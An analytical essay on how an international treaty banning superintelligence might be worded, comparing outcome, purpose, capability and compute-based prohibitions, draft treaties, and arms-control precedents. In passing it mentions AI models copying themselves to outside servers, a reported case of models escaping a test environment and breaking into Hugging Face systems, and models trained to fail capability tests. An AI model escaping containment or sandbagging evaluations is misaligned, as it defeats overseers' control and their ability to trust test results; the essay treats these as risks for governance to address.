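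Spruyt's *Patterns of Regional Integration in Europe and North America* applies the theory to agreements between states and finds that residual rights can matter more than military strength. The United States has often been at a disadvantage when negotiating over bases with much weaker host countries, because the host keeps the residual rights over the site. In 2005 Uzbekistan expelled the American military from a base, after Russia had offered a security relationship with less interference in Uzbek affairs.

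Spruyt expects smaller states to be reluctant to sign an incomplete agreement unless the powerful ones bind themselves by transferring residual rights to a third party. For AI, the smaller states would be those with no frontier developers. If the United States and China kept for themselves the right to fill the gaps, other countries would accept limits whose later content they could hardly influence.

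Third parties use these rights too. Spruyt cites research on how the European Parliament used its discretion in interpreting the rules to gain more power than many member states had intended. A government that worries about a "globalist" regulator would have some evidence for its concern.

But the parties don't have to assign the residual right permanently to one holder. In a study of start-up investments that Hart describes, the economists Kaplan and Strömberg found that contracts often make control depend on measurable results. For example, the investor may take control of the board if earnings fall below a stated level, and the founder gets most of the control back if the company does very well. An AI agreement could work the same way. National regulators might normally decide doubtful cases, but the joint body would take over if an agreed test showed that a model could copy itself to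 outside servers. The parties would have to define this trigger precisely, but they wouldn't need to settle in advance what to do after it.

### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues come closest to a direct answer for frontier AI, although they discuss domestic regulation. One of their example principles is that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". A rule would require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities under a particular protocol. They treat principles and rules as ends of a spectrum, and think the right point on it depends on the requirement and changes over time.

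"From Principles to Rules" recommends that policymakers start mainly with principles but write some requirements as rules from the outset. Regulators and third parties should closely monitor how developers comply, and governments should urgently build regulators' capacity. As safety practices mature, the regime should probably become more rule-based. The paper argues that detailed rules can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, whereas principles adapt better and suit a regulator who doesn't yet know which behaviour would serve the goal. It acknowledges that principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce, which fits Kaplow's account of standards.

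The recommendations depend on seven assumptions, and these do not all carry over to an agreement between states.

| Assumption in Schuett and colleagues | Does it hold between states? |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change fast | Yes |
| Many safety practices are still new | Yes |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Mostly, but a treaty reaches developers only through their governments |
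| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Yes, and governments may also want their own companies to win |
| Regulators have limited expertise and access to information | More so, since rivals have strong reasons to keep secrets |
| Regulators can judge company practices better than they can write detailed rules | No, because no international regulator has the authority to judge them |
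| Developers can handle regulatory uncertainty | Doubtful for states, which may assume the worst about a rival |

At least two laws roughly resemble what Schuett and colleagues proposed. The EU's AI Act, which was new when they wrote, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice followed in July 2025 with more detail on how to do this. California's SB 53, which became law that September, requires each large frontier developer to publish and follow its own safety framework. It's too early to say whether these laws work better than detailed rules would have. But each has an enforcer, the European Commission's AI Office for the AI Act and California's attorney general for SB 53.

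An agreement between states would start without a body in that position, which is the most important of the missing conditions. The body would need staff who understand frontier models, access to the companies (which is a matter of verification) and the authority to tell a government that a practice is inadequate. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions don't hold.

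This suggests that states might have to go in the opposite order. They could begin with a few crude rules that need no trusted judge, such as a cap on training compute, and let the implementing body apply broader principles once it has the expertise and the parties have some confidence in it. The rules would sometimes be wrong and would become outdated, so there should be as few of them as possible. The ozone agreements went from the general to the precise in two years, but no single production run could have destroyed the ozone layer in that time.

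The parties should also settle before signature what happens while they disagree about a case that the rules don't clearly cover. If a disputed training run can go ahead in the meantime, the government behind it benefits from prolonging the dispute. If the run has to wait, that government has a reason to help resolve the dispute, but the other side may stall. A deadline for the decision would limit stalling, and negotiators can agree on one without knowing what technology will cause the dispute.

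## What the central prohibition should name

However much the parties leave for later, one article has to forbid something from the first day. It can name an outcome, a purpose, a capability or an input:

- *Outcome*: "No party shall let an AI system escape human control."
- *Purpose*: "No party shall try to build superintelligence."
- *Capability*: "No party shall build an AI system that can copy itself to outside servers without help."
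- *Input*: "No party shall permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP."

Suppose a company approves a plan for a very capable model in January, trains it in the spring, uses it internally all summer and loses control of it in October. The purpose article could apply in January. The input article applies in the spring, when the training run passes the limit. The capability article applies whenever someone tests the model and finds that it can copy itself, and the outcome article applies in October.

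| The article names | When it applies | Evidence an accuser needs | How to comply only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome | After the harm, or once someone shows that it could happen | The harm itself, or a disputed forecast | Insist that the risk is remote |
| A purpose | From the planning stage | Internal documents, witnesses, public statements | Describe the project as something else |
| A capability | Once a model exists and somebody tests it | Test results that both sides accept | Test weakly, or train the model to fail the test |
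| An input | Before or during training | Chip counts, running time, code | Get the same capability from less computation |

### Hernández's objection to outcomes

Campaigners often ask for a ban on any AI that could lead to human extinction. Hernández (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, argues that this would fail as law, because nobody would be left to enforce a rule that applies only after the catastrophe. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.)

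Hernández, a corporate lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, also thinks that vague wording is more dangerous in an AI ban than in ordinary law. A court that confuses murder with manslaughter does limited harm, and the threat of prison deters most people from coming close to either crime. But an AI ban would probably follow the EU's AI Act and rely on fines. Companies would then treat it as multinationals treat tax law, complying with the wording while avoiding perhaps 80 percent of what legislators intended.

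Hernández proposes banning precursors instead, with exact thresholds and strict liability, which makes a company responsible whatever it intended. The precursors might include the ability to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale or deceive people systematically, though Hernández offers these only as illustrations. If nobody defines the precursors, Hernández expects policymakers to fall back on compute caps and companies to learn to get around them.

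The point about timing is right for an article that applies only after the harm has occurred. It is weaker against the two-sentence article, which applies earlier because it forbids a system that "could" escape control. Violations of that article are hard to prove, because someone has to show what a model could do and the developer holds most of the evidence. Legislators can also choose heavier penalties than fines. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted for the UK Parliament, provides for up to life imprisonment.

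### Where the nuclear numbers are

Hernández uses nuclear arms control as the main precedent, arguing that it succeeded because treaties banned concrete precursors at exact thresholds. The three thresholds Hernández cites are real, but none of them appears in a treaty text.

| Threshold | Where it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Helps inspectors decide how large a diversion they must be able to detect |
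| A missile that carries 500 kg for 300 km | The guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement between exporting countries | Creates a strong presumption against exporting it |
| Zero yield | Negotiators' and governments' statements about the 1996 test ban | Interprets a ban on "any" nuclear explosion |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons from making them, but it does not define a nuclear weapon. The only exact line it draws is between nuclear powers, which had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, and all other states. Scher and colleagues point out that each country settled the details of inspection separately with the IAEA.

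The 8 kg figure isn't a limit on how much plutonium a state may own. At the end of 2023, Japan legally held about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium in the country, under inspection, which is over a thousand times that amount. A state also couldn't justify having a bomb by showing that it contained only 7 kg.

The missile figures restrict exports rather than possession, and they show how states behave near a numerical limit. India and Russia gave their joint BrahMos missile an official range of 290 km. India joined the export regime in 2016 and tested a longer-range version the next year.

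The test ban has no threshold. During the negotiations, the main nuclear powers interpreted it as requiring "zero yield", and the treaty has still not entered into force. Since 2019, American officials have accused Russia of carrying out tests with very small yields, which outsiders can hardly detect.

The nuclear record supports a general prohibition in the treaty, with numbers elsewhere that inspectors and exporters can use to decide when to act. Hernández draws a different lesson but is right that officials need numbers. The comparison is limited because everyone knew by 1968 what a nuclear weapon was, while experts still disagree about what would count as superintelligence. An AI agreement would therefore have to rely more on numbers.

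Negotiators can also put a number in the treaty itself. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons, and argue that such caps prevent disputes over what qualitative terms mean. Parties can still disagree about whether a test exceeded the cap. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding it, based on uncertain seismic readings, and the treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better ways to measure a blast.

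### What commenters replied

One reader of Hernández's essay on the forum LessWrong doubted that outcome definitions were common, since most of the proposals they had seen would limit computation or chips. Hernández accepted that the essay's claim was too broad and said it was mainly about campaigning.

Another commenter used the American ban on assault weapons to argue that precise rules can miss their purpose. The ban listed particular models and features, but many of the features were cosmetic, and powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. The commenter proposed that the United States and China publish a long list of forbidden activities and add that any new route to superintelligence is also forbidden. Hernández replied that companies tend to weaken such texts, and that their lawyers then look for loopholes in the final wording.

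A commenter who works in Tokyo said that Japan's tax authority manages without exact lines, deciding case by case when a breach of the law's spirit is a breach of the law. It publishes answers to companies' questions, but these don't bind it if someone exploits a loophole in bad faith. Hernández worried that companies would move their riskiest work abroad. The bigger obstacle for a treaty is that no such authority exists over rival states.

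Another proposal would reverse the burden of proof and treat every system as AGI unless it is verifiably incapable. One commenter objected that by the same logic a glass of tap water would be a nuclear weapon. Another replied that it's easy to list things that are clearly not nuclear weapons, such as anything that weighs less than a kilogram or existed in 1925. This reply seems the most useful idea in the exchange, because it shows that a treaty can exempt activities that are obviously far from the danger, such as very small training runs, without first defining the danger exactly.

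### Naming the purpose

It would be easy today to prove that some companies aim at superintelligence. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company is, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company". But no company would repeat that after a ban. The same engineers could continue their work and call it a scientific assistant, and an accuser would need leaks, defectors and spies to prove the company's aim.

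A purpose test also misses accidents. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and expressly excludes blindness that is a side effect of legitimate military uses of lasers. Scher and colleagues note that this wording doesn't prevent someone from making a blinding weapon by accident. A company could likewise create superintelligence while trying to build an AI that is better at programming.

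ControlAI's draft makes it an offence to develop superintelligence recklessly as well as deliberately. Good intentions and compliance with a voluntary code are no defence to deliberate development. A developer is reckless if it ignores a substantial risk of producing superintelligence when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have gone ahead. The court presumes a substantial risk if the work has materially improved a "precursor skill", such as breaking into computer systems, manipulating people or acquiring money. A prosecutor can therefore prove much of the case by testing these skills before and after the work.

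Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September. The government does not support it, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Even if the recklessness test worked in Britain, it would be hard to copy into a treaty without a shared court to decide what a reasonable developer does.

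### Naming a capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do. They limit it by computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A treaty article that names a capability alone may therefore apply only after the dangerous model exists.

Deciding where to set the level is also hard. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would apply only in the United States, defines superintelligence in two ways. (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that lawmakers unveiled the bill on 23 September.) The first definition covers AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which may include some models already on sale. The second covers AI that could plan and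 carry out the disempowerment of humanity, an ability nobody can test safely. Nobody can safely test for ControlAI's definition either, since it covers AI that can seriously damage national security by overcoming the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

Narrower capabilities are easier to test. Finke suggests three: replicating without help, doing a large share of today's cognitive work, and carrying out cyberattacks of a given difficulty without supervision. AI companies already have safety policies based on capabilities like these. Capability limits appeal to Finke because an accurate one might never need loosening. A compute cap is only a proxy and also blocks harmless models, so it needs a *relaxation condition*, which loosens the limit once the parties have dealt with the danger.

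Finke argues against forbidding specific capabilities, partly because there is no definition of them that would survive deliberate evasion. Governments would also disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to forbid. For example, the ability to do a large share of today's cognitive work is roughly what the industry hopes to sell. And a developer could comply on paper by testing a model without the tools that bring out its best performance, or by dividing a forbidden ability among several models.

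Finke's preference for a more verifiable limit seems right for the main rule, but capability tests can still help determine when to pause training. Scher and colleagues' draft, for example, lets the implementing body pause an approved training run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities.

### Naming an input

A compute limit applies early and needs fairly ordinary evidence. An inspector can calculate how many operations a company performed from the number of chips it used, how fast they ran and for how long. For example, sixteen H100 chips running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

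But the same capability needs less computation every year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 10^25 FLOP today, its requirement would drop below a 10^24 limit in about two years at the slower rate and about seven months at the faster one. Developers could also spread a run over many small clusters, or let a finished model work for longer on each problem. Lowering the limit helps for a while, but *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding hidden facilities eventually becomes unmanageable as the limit falls.

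Even the unit of compute can leave a loophole. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit (single-precision) numbers. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a lawyer could argue that hardly any of it counts. Scher and colleagues count either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers count in full.

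### Two separate bans in the 2023 draft

Miotti's text (which Finke credits to Miotti and Wasil) was an early attempt to use more than one kind of definition. It prohibits AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and requires safeguards for those above 10^21. A separate paragraph bans human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence, however little computation they need.

The draft does not connect its ban on human-level AI to its compute limit. If a state trained a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and a rival thought the model had reached human level, the rival would have to prove that without relying on the compute limit. The draft defines human-level AI as matching people at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks" but specifies no test.

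It would also have been very disruptive. Because the draft covers possession and use as well as development, parties would have had to withdraw GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, notes that GPT-4 was the first of about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti now argues for prohibiting superintelligence itself instead of slowing all AI. The UK bill from ControlAI, which Miotti runs, requires ministers to monitor computing power but sets no numerical cap on training.

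### How MIRI's draft makes an aim provable

The latest version of MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, connects a general ban to a compute limit. In Article I, each party promises not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence "by any means", and to stop anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. This is modelled on Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear powers promise not to spread their weapons, though Article II of that treaty, in which other states promise not to make any, is arguably a closer match. The draft also goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty by requiring parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to prevent superintelligence in states that have not joined.

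Article I also bans activities that "materially advance toward ASI [artificial superintelligence] as described in this Agreement". A government could argue that "as described in this Agreement" limits this ban to activities that other articles describe. The ban on superintelligence itself has no such limit.

Article II then defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The drafters call this an operational definition, but nobody can test whether a system meets it. On its own, the definition would require an accuser to prove what an AI could do, which is a problem with any "could" wording.

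The solution is a presumption, also in Article II. If the implementing body has not explicitly authorised some AI development, and the development violates the limits in Article IV, it "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Article IV sets these rules:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
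| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The drafters set the main limit slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, to leave some room for better algorithms. The implementing body could revise the figures and authorise exceptions.

Suppose inspectors find that a company ran 20,000 H100s at half speed for five days, which comes to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the presumption, a government alleging a breach of Article I has to prove only that the run exceeded the limit and that nobody had authorised it, rather than that the managers wanted superintelligence. It can prove both points with computer logs and the implementing body's files.

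Article IV already bans that run, but the presumption affects the response to it. The draft permits sanctions and, in extreme cases, targeted military action when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence. The presumption makes an excessive count evidence of that attempt, so the company's government cannot dismiss it as a technical overrun.

Drug laws also presume intent from quantity. In Singapore, the law presumes that someone with more than two grams of pure heroin intends to traffic it, unless that person proves otherwise. MIRI's text doesn't allow for such proof, so a hospital group that miscalculated and used 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP on a protein model would legally count as trying to build superintelligence.

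Under ControlAI's gentler draft, failure to take required precautions can establish recklessness only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". Allowing any rebuttal would bring back arguments about motive, but allowing none could authorise force over an accounting error. A sensible compromise would make the presumption of recklessness final for stopping the training run and admitting inspectors, but let the accused government rebut it before anyone imposes sanctions or uses force.

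The presumption applies only to runs above the limits. A run below them is not presumed innocent, because Article I still forbids superintelligence "by any means". A company that avoids the limits is still subject to the ban, but its accuser must find another way to prove that it was aiming for superintelligence. The IAEA's 8 kg threshold relates to the ban on making a bomb in a similar way.

The wording has two faults. If a company carries out a run of 10^23 FLOP without approval, its government could say the company has broken no "limit", because only the outright prohibitions are limits and approval is a procedure. The text also requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors, while the presumption refers to authorisation by the implementing body. In an earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, one body had both roles, but 30 days of silence counted as approval, which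 was hard to reconcile with a presumption that depends on explicit authorisation. Drafters could fix both faults by applying the presumption to any run that lacks an approval Article IV requires.

### Deployment and use before release

A training limit does not control what anyone does with a finished model. Barnett estimates that a frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government could never prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett concludes that preventing the training of a dangerous model is far easier than containing one afterwards.

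However, some models will be more dangerous than anyone expected, so the article also needs to cover deployment, and it should apply before any public release. Hernández points out that the AI Act bans selling and using certain systems but not building them internally. In July 2026, according to Mondaq, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This happened during testing, so a rule that applied only on release would not have covered it.

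Using a model internally for research may be a greater danger. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could speed up algorithmic progress simply by running. A company could use one for months without releasing it or starting another large training run, and the improvements might let it train its next model without exceeding the compute limit.

The drafts differ in what they ban and what an accuser would have to prove. Miotti's draft bans the use and possession of any system above the limit, so an accuser needs to know only how much computation went into it. MIRI's Article I bans deploying superintelligence, but the presumption applies to development, so an accuser would have to prove that the deployed model was superintelligent. ControlAI makes it an offence to "operate" a superintelligent system, which would include internal use, but only if the person does so intentionally.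 Its separate ban on automated AI research covers that use even when nobody can show that the model is superintelligent.

A drafter could extend MIRI's presumption from the training run to the resulting model. Keeping or running a model from an unauthorised run would then be a breach too, and "running" would include use by the developer's own staff, apart from tests that the implementing body had approved. The article would still have to name a capability to cover models that developers trained lawfully and later found to be dangerous. If an agreed test showed that a model could copy itself to outside servers, its developer would have to stop running it, even if the public had never had access.

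## Whether the wording will cover technology nobody foresaw

Engineers will go on inventing things that the drafters of the central article never thought about. Justin Canfil of Carnegie Mellon University thinks that whether law lags behind technology depends largely on how it was worded. A common view is that law always lags and that governments then have to amend it, which can take rivals years. Canfil's paper *Convergent Flexibility* (2021) describes an experiment in which 450 lawyers and law students argued about a satellite that the drafters of a fictional treaty had not foreseen. The journal *International Organization* published the final version in 2026.

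### Why broad wording might last longer

Canfil accepts that vague treaty wording is easy to evade, because each state can pick the reading that suits it, but does not accept that general wording is. Political scientists had mostly assumed that imprecise treaties were easy to evade, without separating the two kinds of wording.

Under the *Lotus* principle, an invention that fits none of a treaty's prohibitions is permitted. For example, a rule against horse-drawn carriages in a park would have worked in 1885, but it would not have covered the first motor car a year later. A rule against vehicles would have covered it, since hardly anyone would deny that a car is a vehicle. A ban on "disruptive" transport could have led to endless argument over whether the car was allowed, because "disruptive" is vague.

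This suggests that specific wording will restrain states most when the technology is familiar and least when it is new, while general wording will restrain them moderately in both cases. A lawyer whose client wants permission will probably reach roughly the same answer as a neutral lawyer, because other governments won't believe a strained reading, though the two may give different reasons for their answer.

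### A contest about a satellite

Canfil ran the experiment in several waves between 2020 and 2025 as a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. Most participants came through national security law societies at American law schools. Their median age was 25, and about 60 percent were still students. The suggested time was half an hour, but the median participant spent more than two hours and wrote about 600 words.

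The story is set in 2039, when orbits have become crowded. A ten-year-old treaty lets each country have 1,000 "restricted" satellites and any number of "permitted" ones, and it provides no court to settle disputes. One country has built a new satellite, and the participant has to advise on which category it belongs to. Everyone received one of eight versions at random, which combined three choices:

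- The satellite was either ordinary or novel. The ordinary one had a repeating path, though it did not cross its starting point on every pass as earlier satellites did. The novel one followed a path that never quite repeats, shaped by the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon.
- The treaty's definition of "restricted" was either specific or loose. For example, where the specific text referred to a "planetary barycenter" (a centre of mass), the loose text said "gravitational centerpoint". Two of the four provisions in the loose text were general, and the other two were vague.
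- The client was either a neutral registration authority that wanted an unbiased assessment or the government that had built the satellite and considered it a top national priority.

Participants said whether the satellite was restricted and how confident they were. Canfil combined the two answers into a score from −3 (certainly permitted) to 3 (certainly restricted).

### What the lawyers decided

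The average scores below follow from a regression that Canfil reports in *Supplementary Material for Convergent Flexibility*.

| Text and satellite | Neutral client | Interested government |
|---|---|---|
| Specific text, ordinary satellite | 2.06 | 2.08 |
| Specific text, novel satellite | −2.04 | −2.30 |
| Loose text, ordinary satellite | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Loose text, novel satellite | 1.07 | 0.94 |

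With the specific text, participants were confident that the treaty restricted the ordinary satellite and about equally confident that it permitted the novel one. The novel satellite scored more than 4 points lower than the ordinary one under the specific text, but slightly higher under the loose text. Canfil's main result is the difference between those two changes, −4.837, which is very large on a scale whose ends are 6 points apart.

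On the ordinary satellite, however, the loose text scored more than a point lower than the specific text. Specific wording would therefore be the better choice if drafters knew the technology would not change, but nobody drafting an AI agreement knows that.

Working for the interested government lowered the average score by only 0.272, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero; the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.6 to a very slight rise. The score fell most for the ordinary satellite under the loose text, from 0.75 to 0.13. That drop is a little short of the usual standard for significance, but it hints that loose wording gives a motivated lawyer some room to argue. On the novel satellite, the client made almost no difference.

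The client did affect the arguments. Canfil analysed the briefs that recommended restriction with software that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Neutral advisers relied more on the plain meaning of the treaty, while the government's lawyers wrote more about credibility and legitimacy. One participant thought the satellite was "not the type of edge case for which lobbying could make a difference".

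Concern for credibility can also help the country that invented the technology. One adviser to the neutral authority, who was given the specific text and the novel satellite, warned that stretching the treaty would ruin the office's credibility and "penalize a country for its innovation". Concern for reputation seems to strengthen whichever reading the wording already supports, so drafters can't rely on it to correct a badly chosen word.

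### Disagreement behind the averages

Lawyers given the general wording disagreed with each other quite a lot, although Canfil describes its effect as convergence. The regressions in the appendix imply that their scores had a standard deviation of about 2.2, compared with about 1.4 for the specific wording. With an average of roughly 0.7 on this scale, that much spread is possible only if at least one lawyer in six thought the treaty permitted the satellite. The real share may be closer to a third.

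The lawyers' average reading stayed restrictive across satellites and clients, but they did not all agree. A government that wanted to launch the novel satellite could have found a competent lawyer to approve it under either text. Under the loose text, finding one would have been slightly harder, and other governments' lawyers would more often have told their ministers that the launch was a breach.

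### How far the experiment applies

The vague provisions may explain some of that disagreement. Canfil included them to make the test harder, reasoning that a restrictive average would then show that generality had outweighed vagueness. That inference is fair, but nobody received a text that was only general or only vague, so the experiment can't show how much better a purely general text would have done or whether a purely vague one would have failed.

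A bigger problem for drafters is that Canfil knew what the surprise would be. The novel satellite differed from earlier ones in exactly the respect that the specific text defined narrowly and the loose text defined broadly. Real drafters have to guess which word will matter. If the surprise had been a device that hovers on a beam of light instead of orbiting, a broad term for the centre of the orbit might not have helped.

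The participants were also mostly American. About 69 percent were American citizens, while 6 percent, or around 27 people, were Chinese citizens. Canfil found no meaningful differences between subgroups, but 27 people spread over eight versions of a story are too few to show much about how Beijing's legal advisers would read a treaty. Those advisers would also have years of practice defending their government's positions.

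The null result for the client might also be explained by participants writing for a judge instead. The government in the story was imaginary, but one of the named judges was a real and well-known law professor, and the organisers had promised to mark the briefs on clarity, logic and persuasiveness. A lawyer in a real ministry may have more reason to please the client, because the person who wants the satellite may also decide on the lawyer's next promotion.

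A state can read a rule restrictively and still break it, as Canfil acknowledges, because some technologies are so valuable that a state will adopt them anyway. A clear reading makes this harder, because the state has to break the treaty openly, hide what it is doing or persuade others to change the text. Canfil uses two episodes from the history of chemical weapons to argue that the added difficulty can be great enough to matter.

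### Tear gas in Vietnam

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans its parties from using "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" or "analogous" liquids, materials or devices in war. It is under 350 words long and provides for no inspections. Its negotiators seem to have given little thought to tear gas, which police forces continued to use against their own citizens.

In March 1965, news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces were using new and much stronger tear gases in combat, including CS. The United States had signed the Protocol but had not ratified it. American officials argued that these gases were more humane than ordinary weapons, and at first expected the complaints to fade.

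Most governments decided that the Protocol covered the new gases. The U.S. Department of State's *Geneva Protocol* reports that in December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, for a resolution that treated the use of any chemical agent in international armed conflict as illegal. Only Australia and Portugal joined the United States in opposing it. France and many of the others who abstained accepted the broad reading but objected to the resolution for other reasons.

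Britain's response shows that a government can use the novelty of a technology to escape even one of the most broadly worded clauses in arms control. In 1930 Britain had said that the Protocol covered tear gas. In February 1970 the Foreign Secretary told Parliament that this was still the British view, but that CS, unlike older tear gases, was not harmful to people and therefore fell outside the ban. The equally authoritative French text of the Protocol gave this kind of argument some support, because it has *similaires* ("similar") where the English has "other".

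American officials knew their position was weak. An interagency paper from 1971, the U.S. Department of State's *Report on the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, acknowledged that most parties read the Protocol differently and that the International Court of Justice would probably reject the American view on tear gas. It named only Australia, Japan, Portugal and the United Kingdom as having roughly similar positions. But American forces had used the gases widely in combat since 1965, according to the paper, and had continued despite six years of criticism.

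The administration's main obstacle was the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. President Nixon wanted to ratify the Protocol, but the committee refused to approve it on the narrow reading. The Protocol's broad wording gave the committee a strong argument, and the committee could block ratification. An AI agreement could face a similar dispute in the US Senate, but China's legislature is very unlikely to block its own government in this way.

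### What the United States gave up

The United States changed its policy on tear gas but did not accept the restrictive reading of the Protocol, although Canfil concludes that it conceded to that reading. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger advised President Ford to renounce offensive use of tear gas as national policy, not as a legal obligation under the Protocol. Ford did much the same when he signed the ratification in January 1975, repeating the American position that the Protocol "does not cover riot control agents", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*.

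The policy also had exceptions. Ford (1975), in *Executive Order 11850*, ruled out being the first to use riot control agents in a war, except in "defensive military modes to save lives". He gave four examples of what the armed forces could still do:

- control riots in areas under direct American military control, including riots by prisoners of war
- respond to attackers who hide behind civilians, where this could reduce civilian casualties
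- rescue downed aircrews, passengers and escaping prisoners in remote areas
- protect convoys away from the fighting from civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitary groups

The president must approve each use in advance. The words "such as" before the examples allow for others, and a later president could change the policy. An official told the Senate that no law would prevent such a change, though its political consequences could be extremely grave. The Arms Control Association reported that in 2003 President George W. Bush authorised riot control agents in Iraq in certain circumstances, such as riots by civilians.

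By 1975 the concession also gave up fairly little, because American troops had left Vietnam two years earlier. Still, Canfil is probably right that a list of First World War gases would have produced no concession. CS would not have been on the list, so Britain and the United States would not have needed to explain why it was different.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 settled most of the argument with a specific sentence, in which each party "undertakes not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare". This is evidence against relying on broad wording alone. The United States had to defend its position against the Protocol's general words for a decade, but governments still had to negotiate a rule that named the disputed technology. The dispute continued even under the new rule, because many experts thought that using the gases in a military operation in Iraq would break it.

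### What happened in Salisbury

Canfil's example of failure is the Chemical Weapons Convention. It is more than 200 pages long, and an annex lists particular chemicals and chemical families in three groups called schedules. The schedules did not include the novichoks, a new family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had secretly developed during the Cold War, partly to get around the coming ban.

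In March 2018, somebody in the English city of Salisbury used a novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had worked for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Canfil argues that other governments could not accuse Russia of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention because the nerve agent was not on its lists, so they had to negotiate, with difficulty, to add it.

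Canfil writes that the Skripals and four other people died, but only one person did. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, describe how Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley found a discarded perfume bottle in late June 2018. Sturgess sprayed some of its contents on her wrists and died nine days after falling ill. Rowley survived, as did the Skripals and a police officer whom the poison had made seriously ill.

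### The general rule behind the lists

The legal claim is also wrong, and this matters more for drafting. Article II of the Convention, which the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons) publishes on its website, defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose. The definition works in three steps:

1. A toxic chemical is one whose "chemical action on life processes" can kill people or animals, incapacitate them for a time or harm them permanently.
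2. Every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a purpose that the Convention allows, such as medicine, industry, research or protection against chemical weapons.
3. Even then, the types and quantities have to be consistent with that purpose.

A novichok easily meets this definition when an attacker smears it on a door handle. The schedules serve a different purpose, which Article II describes as "the application of verification measures". They list what governments should declare and what inspectors should look for. Under the guidelines in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* (2019), one criterion for adding a chemical to Schedule 1, the most restricted group, is that somebody has already developed, produced, stockpiled or used it "as a chemical weapon as defined in Article II". That criterion would make little sense if only listed chemicals could be weapons.

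Governments read the Convention this way at the time. Eleven days after the attack, the leaders of France, Germany, the United States and Britain issued a joint statement, published by the UK government as *Salisbury attack* (2018). It called any such use by a party "a clear violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention". Russia denied responsibility for the poisoning, which is a dispute about facts. All four governments have large legal departments and are unlikely to have made so basic a mistake if the missing entry had made the attack lawful.

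The same thing happened after the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020. The OPCW (2020) found a nerve agent that was similar to the novichoks members had just added to the schedules but was not itself listed. Its director-general, Fernando Arias, had already said that the Convention treats any poisoning with a nerve agent as a use of chemical weapons, according to The Moscow Times' *Chemical Arms Watchdog Voices Grave Concern Over Navalny Case* (2020).

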